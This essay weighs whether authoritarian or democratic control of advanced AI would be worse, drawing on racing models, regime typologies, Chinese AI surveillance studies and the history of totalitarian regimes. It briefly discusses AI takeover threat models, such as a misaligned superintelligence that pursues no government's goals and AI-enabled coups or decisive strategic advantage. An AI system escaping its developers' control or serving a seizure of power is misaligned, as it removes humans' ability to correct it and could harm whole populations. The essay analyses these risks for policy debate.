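# Would authoritarian control of advanced AI be worse than democratic control?

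## What exactly is being compared?

Advanced AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work, including AI research and military planning. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. Companies in the United States and China lead the effort to build such systems, and many people in American politics and the AI industry believe that the future would go much worse if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) controlled them than if the American government did. The comparative premise is the general form of this belief, that the expected future is much worse if an authoritarian state controls advanced AI than if a democracy does. The regime difference is the gap in expected value between those two outcomes, and a person can accept that the gap exists but think it is small.

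In April 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ("USG" is the US government) and asked whether anyone had written a justification for that assumption. The contributor, who was neither American nor Chinese, granted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of a great power, and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. One commenter pointed to American courts, voters and newspapers. Another predicted that the CCP would share the wealth from AI more equally, and considered that at least a hundred times more important than free speech. A third thought a superintelligence would be so much more powerful than any human political system that the choice of constitution would hardly matter. They disagreed partly because they were answering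 different questions.

Little had changed a year later, when *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong essay from June 2026, said it was "accepted wisdom" in the West that an American victory would be preferable, while acknowledging that it had no survey to prove this.

### The premise inside the argument for racing

The premise that authoritarian control would be worse supports an argument for racing to build advanced AI as the lesser evil. Racing is dangerous, since hurried developers cut corners on safety and a frightened rival may lash out. But according to this argument, a country should race anyway, because holding back would not stop the technology and would let the rival build it first, which would be worse. Unless losing the race would be much worse than winning it, the argument gives no reason to accept the danger.

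The investor Marc Andreessen put the claim in its strongest form when he called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI, in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But people can accept the premise without accepting every conclusion that others draw from it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* agrees that the more AI matters, the more it matters that the free world gets it first, but concludes that safety rules would have a negligible effect on the race.

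*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the argument a mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winning team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

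The comparative premise enters through *e*, which stands for "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 regards a safe AI in a rival's hands as no better than a disaster. If both sides take equal care, a team expects *s* from winning and *s*(1 − *e*) from losing, so winning is worth *s* × *e* more. When nobody knows how capable any team is, *n* teams settle on a safety level of μ/(*en*), or on full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams and μ = 1, both choose *s* = 1/2 when enmity is 1, which means an even chance of disaster, and full safety when enmity is 0.5.

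So believing the premise can make a race more dangerous, whether or not the premise is true. The model is limited, though, because its numbers represent what each team wants, which may have little to do with what would be good for the world. For example, a team could set *e* close to 1 out of national pride. The model also assumes a single winner.

The lesser-evil argument tends to leave out the comparison between racing and not racing. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes finishing a race ahead of China from being better off than under a strategy that avoids the race. Two racing countries may each finish poorer or less safe than they began, whichever comes out stronger. The comparative premise ranks only two ways a race might end, so it doesn't cover an agreement to slow down.

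### Kinds of government

Political scientists define authoritarianism as the absence of democracy. In Mounk's interview *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators*, Loxton, a political scientist, gives the usual minimum requirements for democracy: free and fair elections, universal adult suffrage and broad civil liberties. A government that lacks any one of these counts as authoritarian. This residual category, as Loxton calls it, includes ruling monarchies, military juntas, single-party states and personalist regimes, in which one leader rather than a party, army or family controls policy and appointments. People who discuss AI and democracy usually have liberal democracies in mind, where courts and legislatures also constrain the executive.

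The distinction between authoritarian and totalitarian government comes mainly from Juan Linz, a Spanish political scientist who had lived under Franco. Franco's Spain was not a democracy, but Linz thought it was too different from Hitler's Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union to belong in the same category. In 1964 he set out the difference along four dimensions. He and Stepan later used these dimensions in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes* to compare the main types of regime.

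| | Democracy | Authoritarian regime | Totalitarian regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent organisations | Extensive, with legal protection | Few in politics, often many in the economy and society | Almost none; the official party has a monopoly of power |
| Ideology | Commitment to citizenship, fair contest and minority rights | Characteristic attitudes, but no guiding doctrine | An elaborate doctrine that promises a reachable utopia |
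| Mobilisation | Citizens organise themselves | Little, except at certain moments | Compulsory mass organisations; hostility to private life |
| Leadership | Free elections and constitutional limits | A leader or small group within ill-defined but fairly predictable limits | No defined limits, and great unpredictability |

Linz treated authoritarian and totalitarian regimes as separate types. But most people now use "authoritarian" for any government whose rulers face weak legal limits and cannot be removed through free and fair elections. Totalitarian regimes are then the extreme kind of authoritarian regime, in which rulers also try to control belief, private life and all independent organisation.

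Loxton regards North Korea as the only unambiguously totalitarian regime left, and Mounk describes China as clearly authoritarian but not totalitarian. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* of a "global totalitarian dictatorship", which is a different kind of regime from China's present government by Mounk's description. The argument therefore also needs to show that AI would turn an authoritarian regime into a totalitarian one.

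"Authoritarian" is also a very broad label. Linz and Stepan found that the old three-way scheme would classify as authoritarian 116 of the 125 countries that fell short of stable democracy between 1978 and 1987. They therefore added more types, including "post-totalitarian" for states such as the Soviet Union after Stalin.

Datasets use fixed rules to classify countries as democracies or autocracies. The best known comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of country experts detailed questions and uses a statistical model to reconcile their answers. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) uses the resulting scores to sort countries into four categories. A country is a democracy if it scores above 2 out of 4 on multiparty elections, above 2 out of 4 on free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on an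 index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. It is a liberal democracy if it also scores above 3 out of 4 on transparent law enforcement and on access to justice for men and for women, and above 0.8 on an index of personal liberties and checks on the executive. Any country that fails the democracy test is an autocracy. It is an electoral autocracy if it at least formally holds multiparty elections for the executive and the legislature, and a closed autocracy if it does not.

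Lührmann and colleagues admit that the cut-offs are arbitrary. Macedonia scored 0.53 on the electoral index in 2016, just enough to count as a democracy, but the margin of error extended down to 0.48. According to Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*, Zambia once changed category after its score had barely moved from 0.49. Other well-known datasets classify roughly 7 to 12 per cent of cases differently from this one. The latest count, in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), is 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, but because of borderline cases the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The report also moves the United States down from liberal to electoral democracy.

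The categories are still useful. China is a closed autocracy, far from any of the disputed boundaries. But two governments can become more or less alike without either changing category, and how much it matters which of them controls advanced AI presumably depends on how different they are.

The ratings also measure how a state treats its own political community, or sometimes only part of that community. Our World in Data points out that Switzerland has counted as a liberal democracy since 1849, although Swiss women could not vote until 1971. Foreigners living under the influence of a democracy with very powerful AI would have no vote in it either, so the LessWrong question about non-citizens is harder to answer than it looks.

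### Four things that "control" can mean

"American AI" can refer to the country whose companies build a system, the people who give it orders, the kind of government that country has afterwards, or the values the system acts on. Most arguments that authoritarian control would be worse shift from one of these meanings to another. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), for instance, reasons from the political system in which the most capable AI is developed to the rules for its use, and from those rules to whose interests it serves.

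The companies that build advanced AI may not keep control of it. Several LessWrong commenters expected governments to take over the leading projects as they neared superintelligence, much as no state would leave the first nuclear bomb to a private firm. One of them asked why American possession of AGI would put "democracy" in charge, rather than whoever held office at the time. A datacentre's location also may not show who controls it. Amodei notes that some undemocratic countries host large datacentres for companies from democracies, and could in principle seize them.

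Control of advanced AI also doesn't determine what kind of government follows. A small group might carry out an AI-enabled coup, using AI in place of the soldiers, officials and workers it would otherwise need. A democracy could then become an autocracy soon after its engineers finish the system. An autocracy could also become a democracy, though one commenter thought this less likely because American voters would get a few chances to change course before anyone settled the long-term future, while Chinese citizens might get none.

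The AI's own values are another separate matter. Another commenter noted that Chinese models often express Western-sounding attitudes because of the text developers train them on. And if developers fail to align a superintelligence, so that it doesn't pursue the goals they intended, it will not follow any government's values. The developers' nationality would then matter only because it affected the chance of that failure.

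Suppose a company in a democracy builds the first advanced AI. Suppose also, using arbitrary numbers, that there is a 0.8 chance that accountable officials command it, a 0.8 chance, given that, that the country stays democratic, and a 0.8 chance, given both, that the system follows values its citizens would endorse. The chance that all three conditions hold is about 0.51. If any failure leaves the world no better off than authoritarian control would have, democratic control loses almost half of its supposed advantage. Someone who defends a large difference between the regimes has to believe that all three conditions are likely to hold, or that a democracy where one fails would still do less harm than an autocracy working as its rulers intend.

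### How long, and how far ahead?

The premise can concern harm to people alive now, harm over several generations, or the value of the whole future. For people alive now, the relevant measures are imprisonment, poverty, war, health and freedom. The reply about sharing wealth is about these people, as is the objection from other commenters who cited China's repression in Xinjiang.

Over generations, the comparison depends on how long a regime lasts and what replaces it. Mexico's ruling party lost power in 2000 after holding it since 1929. China adopted markets after Mao while keeping the language of socialism. If bad governments tend to fall or soften, authoritarian control may be terrible for the generation that lives under it but only modestly worse than democratic control for that generation's great-grandchildren.

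The whole future could include vastly more people than have ever lived, over such long periods that seventy years of tyranny would barely matter unless they changed what came after. On this horizon, whether authoritarian control would be worse depends on value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and will very probably always do so. A dictator could lock in values, but so could a confident democratic majority. If lock-in is possible, even a small difference in its probability or its content can outweigh everything on the shorter horizons. Someone could therefore coherently judge CCP control far worse than democratic control over the next fifty years but little different over the next million, or the reverse.

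Much also depends on whether a race produces one global winner, as the strongest statements of the premise assume. The winner would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much thinking about AI policy rests on this possibility. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington holds a similar belief, that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. Such a lead would be hard to achieve. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it relative to its holder's situation, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since a country with better AI still has to reckon with an enemy's nuclear missiles.

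Decisive advantage and lock-in are distinct. A dominant power might hold elections and keep changing its mind, and several rival powers could each make their own values permanent at home.

Suppose instead that several armed blocs all have advanced AI and none can overpower the rest. An American "victory" would then do little for people in China, whose government would have the technology anyway. Whether a democracy or an autocracy led would matter only through the balance between the blocs, which affects how likely they are to fight and which of them shapes the countries in between.

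A modest lead is less dramatic still. One participant in the 2025 thread argued that real decisions are rarely between American AGI and Chinese AGI, and that a more realistic choice is whether China follows the United States after six to twelve months or after three to six. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months and rejects the idea of a finish line. The value of such a lead depends on whether its holder can turn it into a larger advantage before the rival catches up.

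A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares AI with nuclear weapons. The Second World War would surely have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered as much in the Cold War. Nobody has settled which case AI resembles, and *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that neither the competing governments nor the competing companies have a clear vision of "winning". For the questioner who was neither American nor Chinese, a single winner would mean living under one foreign power's decisions, perhaps permanently. If there were several blocs, much would depend on which one claimed their country, and a lead of a few months might make no noticeable difference to them.

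## How would AI change what an authoritarian government can do?

Rulers who want to repress a large population need many people to read mail, follow suspects, guard prisons and fire on crowds. The strongest case that authoritarian control of advanced AI would be worse than democratic control starts from this dependence. If AI could do the work, a ruler would no longer need people willing to do it.

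East Germany shows how many people repression used to require. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about one spy for every 66 citizens, according to earlier research cited in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020). A government has to recruit, train and arm such a force, and most dictatorships cannot do this on anything like that scale.

Authoritarian rulers also have to keep their soldiers and police loyal. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Armed forces can also turn on the ruler. Frantz and colleagues count 198 autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third of them to coups and 16 per cent to protests. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for only 9 per cent of the falls and protests for 23 per cent. Insiders carry out coups, and protesters have little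 hope against a government whose soldiers and police are all prepared to shoot, so both coups and successful protests depend heavily on people disobeying the ruler.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described an extreme version of this idea in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines millions of robotic police and soldiers who obey one political leader perfectly, which would make both coups and popular revolts impossible. Even if such a regime did not last forever, a few decades of it would be very bad for the people who lived under it.

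AI would make any government less dependent on people who can refuse its orders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns Americans that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders to which trained soldiers would be more likely to object. But a democracy also has courts, a legislature and elections to limit its government, for as long as they hold. These are weak or absent by definition in an authoritarian regime, so the reluctance of soldiers and officials may be the most important limit left. Replacing them with AI is therefore a reason to think authoritarian control would be worse, as well as a reason to fear powerful governments in general.

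### Amodei's four tools

Amodei describes four uses of AI that could strengthen an autocracy. One is fully autonomous weapons, which would replace soldiers and police. Millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by a powerful AI, might defeat any army in the world and also follow each of the country's own citizens. Nobody has such a force yet, and most of the drones in use in Ukraine still rely partly on human operators.

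AI surveillance would replace informers. Amodei argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into almost any computer system, then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. With enough recording devices, it could do the same for in-person conversations. A government could then compile a list of everyone who disagreed with it on any issue, including people who had never said so.

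Propaganda would reduce the number of people a ruler had to coerce. Some users already form strong attachments to AI companions, and Amodei expects that a personal AI agent that had known someone for years could win them over to almost any ideology. The evidence for this is thinner than for the other tools. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan tells Truex that attention stays limited however much information there is, so propagandists still have to get people to notice them. Her point applies well to floods of machine-written posts, but less to an assistant that its user consults all day.

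The remaining tool is strategic advice, from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck". It could help a ruler with diplomacy, military planning and research, and with making the best use of the other tools. It might also let a dictator rely less on capable ministers and generals, who are often good at plotting too.

Amodei then ranks the groups that might misuse these tools. The CCP comes first, because China combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance state. He thinks the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from the CCP's use of AI. Democracies with advanced AI come second, because tools that need so few people to operate them could bypass the safeguards that normally stop a government from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. Undemocratic countries that host large datacentres are third, and AI companies,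 including Amodei's own, are fourth.

### From repression at home to power abroad

The argument shows that everyone else should fear the same outcome only if AI also lets an autocracy dominate other countries. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

*Situational Awareness* uses the Gulf War of 1991 for the same purpose. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years, defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, in which case a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.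 The comparison is incomplete, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its crews, and a lead in AI research becomes a military lead only after someone does both.

Nuclear weapons are an obvious obstacle to conquest, but Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment when a nuclear response made sense, or its leaders might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over an attack by a swarm of drones. Amodei doesn't claim to know that deterrence would fail, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. Aschenbrenner is more confident and thinks that whoever led in superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. Both are guessing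 about technology that does not exist. Attacking would also be much harder than defending, because the defender needs only a few warheads to get through and the attacker would have to be nearly certain of stopping them all.

Another objection is that defences will improve along with attacks, since drones can fight drones and people may learn to resist propaganda. Amodei answers that such defences would require comparably powerful AI, so the outcome depends on the balance of power between those who have it. That balance may not be stable, because each generation of AI can help build the next, which might let a small lead grow.

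Even if a balance of power holds, Amodei fears a world like that of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several blocs cannot conquer one another but each represses its own people, who have no powerful AI to resist with. If other countries led in AI, that would not by itself free these people, but Amodei thinks a coalition of democracies with a large enough lead could contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

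In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic applies the same reasoning to two possible versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are one to two years ahead, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the second, the United States has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The CCP quickly adopts them in its economy, army and security services, while cheap Chinese datacentres spread through poorer countries and give China influence there.

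In this second scenario, China nearly matches the United States but does not overtake it. Anthropic claims that this would be dangerous enough, partly because a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". According to the paper, the Chinese army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose chip supply it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its claims carefully but not to dismiss them.

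### What AI has done for the police so far

The best evidence on whether AI helps an autocracy keep control comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported between 2014 and 2020 to about three million government contracts. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

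Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area smaller than a province) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would therefore be misleading.

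The researchers got around this with the weather. Some combinations of rain, thunder, wind and so on make unrest more likely, and officials cannot control them. If AI suppresses unrest, then weather that favours it should have a smaller effect in places where the police have already accumulated more AI. Measured in standard deviations, the main estimate was:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police stock of AI)

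The effect of the weather was 0.92 with an average stock of AI and 0.69, a quarter lower, with a stock one standard deviation above average. The reduction was more than half where police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI, although the cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies also made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect modern or well-run local government.

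This is careful work, but the result is not very firm. In two of the four versions of the main test, it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten if AI had no effect. The stock of AI, unlike the weather, was not random, so other factors linked to it could explain some of the reduction in unrest. A reduction of a quarter also leaves most of the unrest in place, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

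In the same study, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. So AI replaced some human enforcers but also created work for others.

The purchases also helped the AI industry. In the two years after its first police contract from an area with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and many of these were for ordinary commercial customers. Repression seems to have advanced technology in this industry, although people sometimes hope it will hold back an autocracy's technology.

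Fewer protests do not necessarily mean a longer-lived regime. Frantz and colleagues tested how digital repression related to each in the world's dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They combined six expert ratings of how far each government censored, monitored or shut down the internet and social media, and followed changes within each country. More digital repression in one year was associated with a lower risk of protest in the next. They give the example of Cambodia, where the government responded to unrest after a fraudulent election in 2013 by temporarily blocking Facebook, creating a "Cyber War Team" to watch for dissent and taking control of much of the telecommunications industry. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

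The link between digital repression and regime survival was small and statistically insignificant. Seventeen years may be too short a period to detect one, since regimes rarely fall. Frantz and colleagues also found that governments that increased digital repression used torture and imprisonment more. The technology seems to have helped human enforcers choose their victims, and it did not replace the enforcers. Much of the repression that the ratings measure is also crude. Eritrea, for example, scores highly because switching off the internet takes little skill. The study therefore provides little evidence either way about the systems Amodei has in mind.

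Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, comes closest to those systems. Anthropic describes how security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric data collection and communications monitoring on a scale that people alone could not have achieved. But much of the repression in China has still depended on people. *Situational Awareness* mentions the detention of a million Uyghurs and the government's recruitment of citizens to report on their neighbours. The camps also needed guards, who evidently did what the authorities required. Xinjiang therefore shows how much an autocracy can already do with willing enforcers, but it is little guide to what happens when enforcers are unwilling.

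Censors once had to rely on human operators to get through the enormous volume of material online, but they now also use language models. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system that spans the state and private companies and uses powerful AI. People are still involved, however. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that Chinese rules for generative AI require human review of politically sensitive functions, and that since March 2022 large platforms have had to file the details of their recommendation algorithms with the state.

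### Selling the tools abroad

Anthropic argues that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent, and that a Chinese lead in AI would make this worse. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies, and found that a first police contract from an area with recent unrest roughly tripled the likelihood that a company would begin to export. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes, and reports that private Israeli companies had sold spying software to Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Nicaragua and others. If democracies led in AI, the trade would continue unless they also controlled their own exporters.

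It is less clear what the buyers achieve. *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?* (Daminov, 2024) compared 83 undemocratic regimes and found that some technologically advanced ones seldom used covert digital repression, while some less advanced ones used it often. The internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, quoted in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, doubt that Chinese infrastructure makes a government more repressive if it has not already embraced authoritarianism. Their view is compatible with Anthropic's claim about autocrats, because imported technology may make existing dictatorships more effective without turning any democracy into one.

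### False alarms

Digital tools also change the timing of repression. A game-theoretic model in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) predicts that as technology advances, rulers will increasingly try to stop protests before they begin. To do that, they have to predict who will cause trouble.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI will be less useful for finding dissidents than authoritarian governments hope, because serious dissidents are rare. If a population of one million contains ten real threats, a system that classifies 99 per cent of people correctly will catch nearly all ten. It will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be right. The police can pursue everyone flagged and make enemies, or set a stricter threshold and miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's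 calibration dilemma and argue that no amount of computing power will remove it.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic is right, but their conclusion goes too far. If the same system were 99.99 per cent accurate, it would flag only about 100 innocent people, and roughly one flag in eleven would be right. Advanced AI could also check everyone on the first list by reading years of their messages. Human analysts have to do that work now, and Anastasopoulos and Lian identify them as the bottleneck.

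Other parts of their argument would still hold if AI improved. Once people know what the system detects, they change their behaviour by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or holding up blank sheets of paper, as protesters did in China in November 2022. Local officials also misuse the system. Also in 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to protest about money they had lost access to in a banking scandal. Abuses like this fed the anger behind the November protests, and in December Beijing abandoned most of its pandemic restrictions.

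The dilemma matters only to a government that has to fear the anger of the people it wrongly accuses. Iran's rulers installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining an uprising in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and perhaps more than 30,000 people died. They see this as evidence that surveillance can do little. It is also evidence for Amodei's mechanism, since the regime lasted because it could find people willing to kill, and with autonomous weapons it would not have needed them.

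*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian 2026) argues that a government that can see everything still needs people to act on what it sees, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. This is true of every autocracy today. Robots that can do the work of police and soldiers would do more to change it than better surveillance would.

### What frightened people tell a dictator

Dictators also have trouble finding out what their subjects think, because frightened people do not tell them. Frantz and colleagues expect technology to ease this problem. For instance, the CCP often leaves complaints about local corruption online so that it can monitor its own officials.

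In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) expect AI to distort autocrats' decisions. In a passage that appears in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, they argue that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their ideologies and fantasies at the expense of a finer understanding of the world. They base this argument on feedback. If a hiring algorithm in a democracy discriminates against a racial group, members of that group can protest, sue or complain to a newspaper, and someone may fix it. In a dictatorship, people who notice an error have good reason to keep quiet, so the ruler may go on trusting the system.

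The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that people who fear punishment change what they write, which leaves less useful information in the data that a censorship system learns from. Yang tested this with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China, according to the summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The AI became less accurate at censorship as the amount of earlier censorship and repression increased, and more data did not easily solve the problem. The loss of accuracy was greater during crises, when people reveal what they really think and a dictator most needs the system to work.

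More capable AI would probably remove some of this weakness. A system trained only on censored Chinese posts may have no examples of the criticism that suddenly appears in a crisis, but a large language model is also trained on a great deal of uncensored text from other countries, so it can recognise a complaint that nobody has made in China before. Surveillance could also go beyond public posts. People write more freely to their families than they do in public, and what they buy, where they go and whom they meet may reveal opinions they never express. AI could also check local officials' reports against satellite images or bank records, which would make it harder for officials to lie to the central government.

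A political obstacle to honest advice might remain, because somebody has to build the dictator's AI adviser and decide what it may say. Developers who fear the dictator have a strong reason to train it to confirm the official doctrine, however intelligent it is. A ruler who wanted the truth could demand a private, uncensored model, and some surely would. Others have punished every person who brought them bad news, and might have little patience for hearing it from a machine.

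Poor information could make a regime more fragile, which weakens the claim that AI would entrench autocracies. It could equally lead a ruler to start a war in the belief that it would be short. *Spirals of Delusion* says in its subtitle that AI "makes dictators more dangerous". The information problem therefore does little to show that AI would be harmless in a dictator's hands.

### How fast would this happen?

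The most direct attack on Anthropic's paper comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the newsletter ChinAI. He first mocks its timetable. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017, and transformative AI always seems to him to be two years away. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and the May 2026 paper predicts it by 2028.

Ding's more substantial point is that powerful technologies spread slowly. Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that each took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. Adoption may be particularly slow in China, which has large cloud-computing companies but whose businesses use the cloud at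 only half the American rate. Ding traces the claim that armies can field new AI in weeks to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there.

Ding also rejects the choice between two scenarios. Ding argues that China keeping pace in AI would be far from enough to entrench repression around the world, and that Anthropic is making the reverse of the mistake people made when they expected the internet to spread democracy. AI systems also don't divide neatly into American and Chinese ones. Perplexity, an American company, has offered its customers a Chinese model, and previously supported a version of another Chinese model that it had retrained to remove the censorship.

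Other researchers also object to technological determinism. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that AI favours autocracies because they can use it without oversight. In the conversation with Truex, the political scientist Molly Roberts recalls that social media helped both protesters and governments, depending on who used it better, and expects much the same of AI. But she adds that because AI is automated and works without humans, it allows for more authoritarian technology in some cases. For example, a dictator might use AI to replace police, which was never possible with social media.

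A ChinAI reader objected that Ding's essay did not take seriously the prospect of massive improvements in a short time, and gave only one sentence to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The objection seems fair. Amodei notes that in only four years AI went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. When Mozilla got access to Anthropic's Mythos model, it fixed more security flaws in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. Ding does allow that AI might differ from earlier technologies, but counters with the example of a small OpenAI team that let AI write all its code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after it. That problem is specific to particular models, and later ones may be able to clean up their own code.

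Governments may not adopt AI as quickly as it improves, and they may adopt some tools sooner than others. A security ministry can start using AI before the rest of the economy does. Chinese police departments were buying facial recognition within three months of local unrest, and better software can use the cameras, phones and records that a government already has. Surveillance will probably come before robotic police and soldiers, because someone has to manufacture the robots in huge numbers, maintain them and learn to trust them with weapons. AI may speed up that work too. Until the robots are ready, a government would know far more about its opponents but would still need people to arrest them.

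## Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

A dictator who no longer needed human soldiers, police and informers would be much harder to overthrow. But the regime could still end when the dictator died, or if a stronger country invaded or the dictator's heirs stopped believing in it. Stable totalitarianism is the possibility that a totalitarian regime avoids these endings and dominates the world, or much of it, for an extremely long time. Even a small probability of this could account for much of the difference between authoritarian and democratic control of advanced AI.

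### How totalitarian regimes have ended

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, researcher Stephen Clare's profile for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of earlier regimes to war, internal resistance and failed succession.

War ended several dictatorships quickly. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years and defeated Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in the four years they ruled. Resistance has seldom worked without help from inside the regime. In Romania in December 1989, for example, Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days of the first protests, after the army changed sides.

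Succession usually works more slowly. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and it collapsed in 1991, six years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. But the Chinese Communist Party is still in power after 77 years, so a regime can evidently stop being totalitarian without falling.

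Most autocracies have been much less durable than these. Frantz and colleagues count 198 that fell between 1946 and 2000, or between three and four a year. If about 75 existed in a typical year, which is only a rough assumption, about 5 per cent fell each year, and half of any group would have fallen within 14 years. Military juntas have usually been short-lived. The longest survivors include regimes in which a party could outlive its leaders, as in the Soviet Union (74 years), Mexico (71) and China. North Korea has lasted 78 years by passing power from father to son.

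### Caplan's argument

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or had merely been unlucky. The world would have little to fear from them in the very long run if they were bound to fail, but if they had been unlucky, later dictators could learn from their mistakes.

Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian regimes. *The totalitarian threat* attributes most of the terror under Stalin, Hitler and Mao to an attempt to turn ordinary people into willing servants, and says only a small fraction was needed to stay in power. A successor who doesn't share the founder's ambition can therefore relax the terror and stay in power. Successors often don't share it. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, about the forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*,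 Caplan argues that a stable regime attracts "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who vastly outnumber the true believers after two generations.

Contact with freer countries makes this worse for the regime. Party officials who could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier lost faith in their own system. A regime could try to keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma in extracts from the chapter that he published on the economics website Econlib (2005).

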